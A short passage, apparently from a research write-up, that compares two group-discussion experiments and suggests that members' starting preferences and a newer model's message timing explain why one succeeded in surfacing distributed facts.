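The starting preferences may also explain why this experiment succeeded and the one with cities did not. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so no single wrong favourite dominated the discussion. Preferences may not be the only reason, because this experiment also used a newer model that timed its messages to the conversation. A committee whose director and consultant both want the fast-track lane more closely resembles the groups whose members all leaned towards the wrong city. For such a committee, drawing out more facts may achieve little unless the members also agree beforehand how to weigh them.
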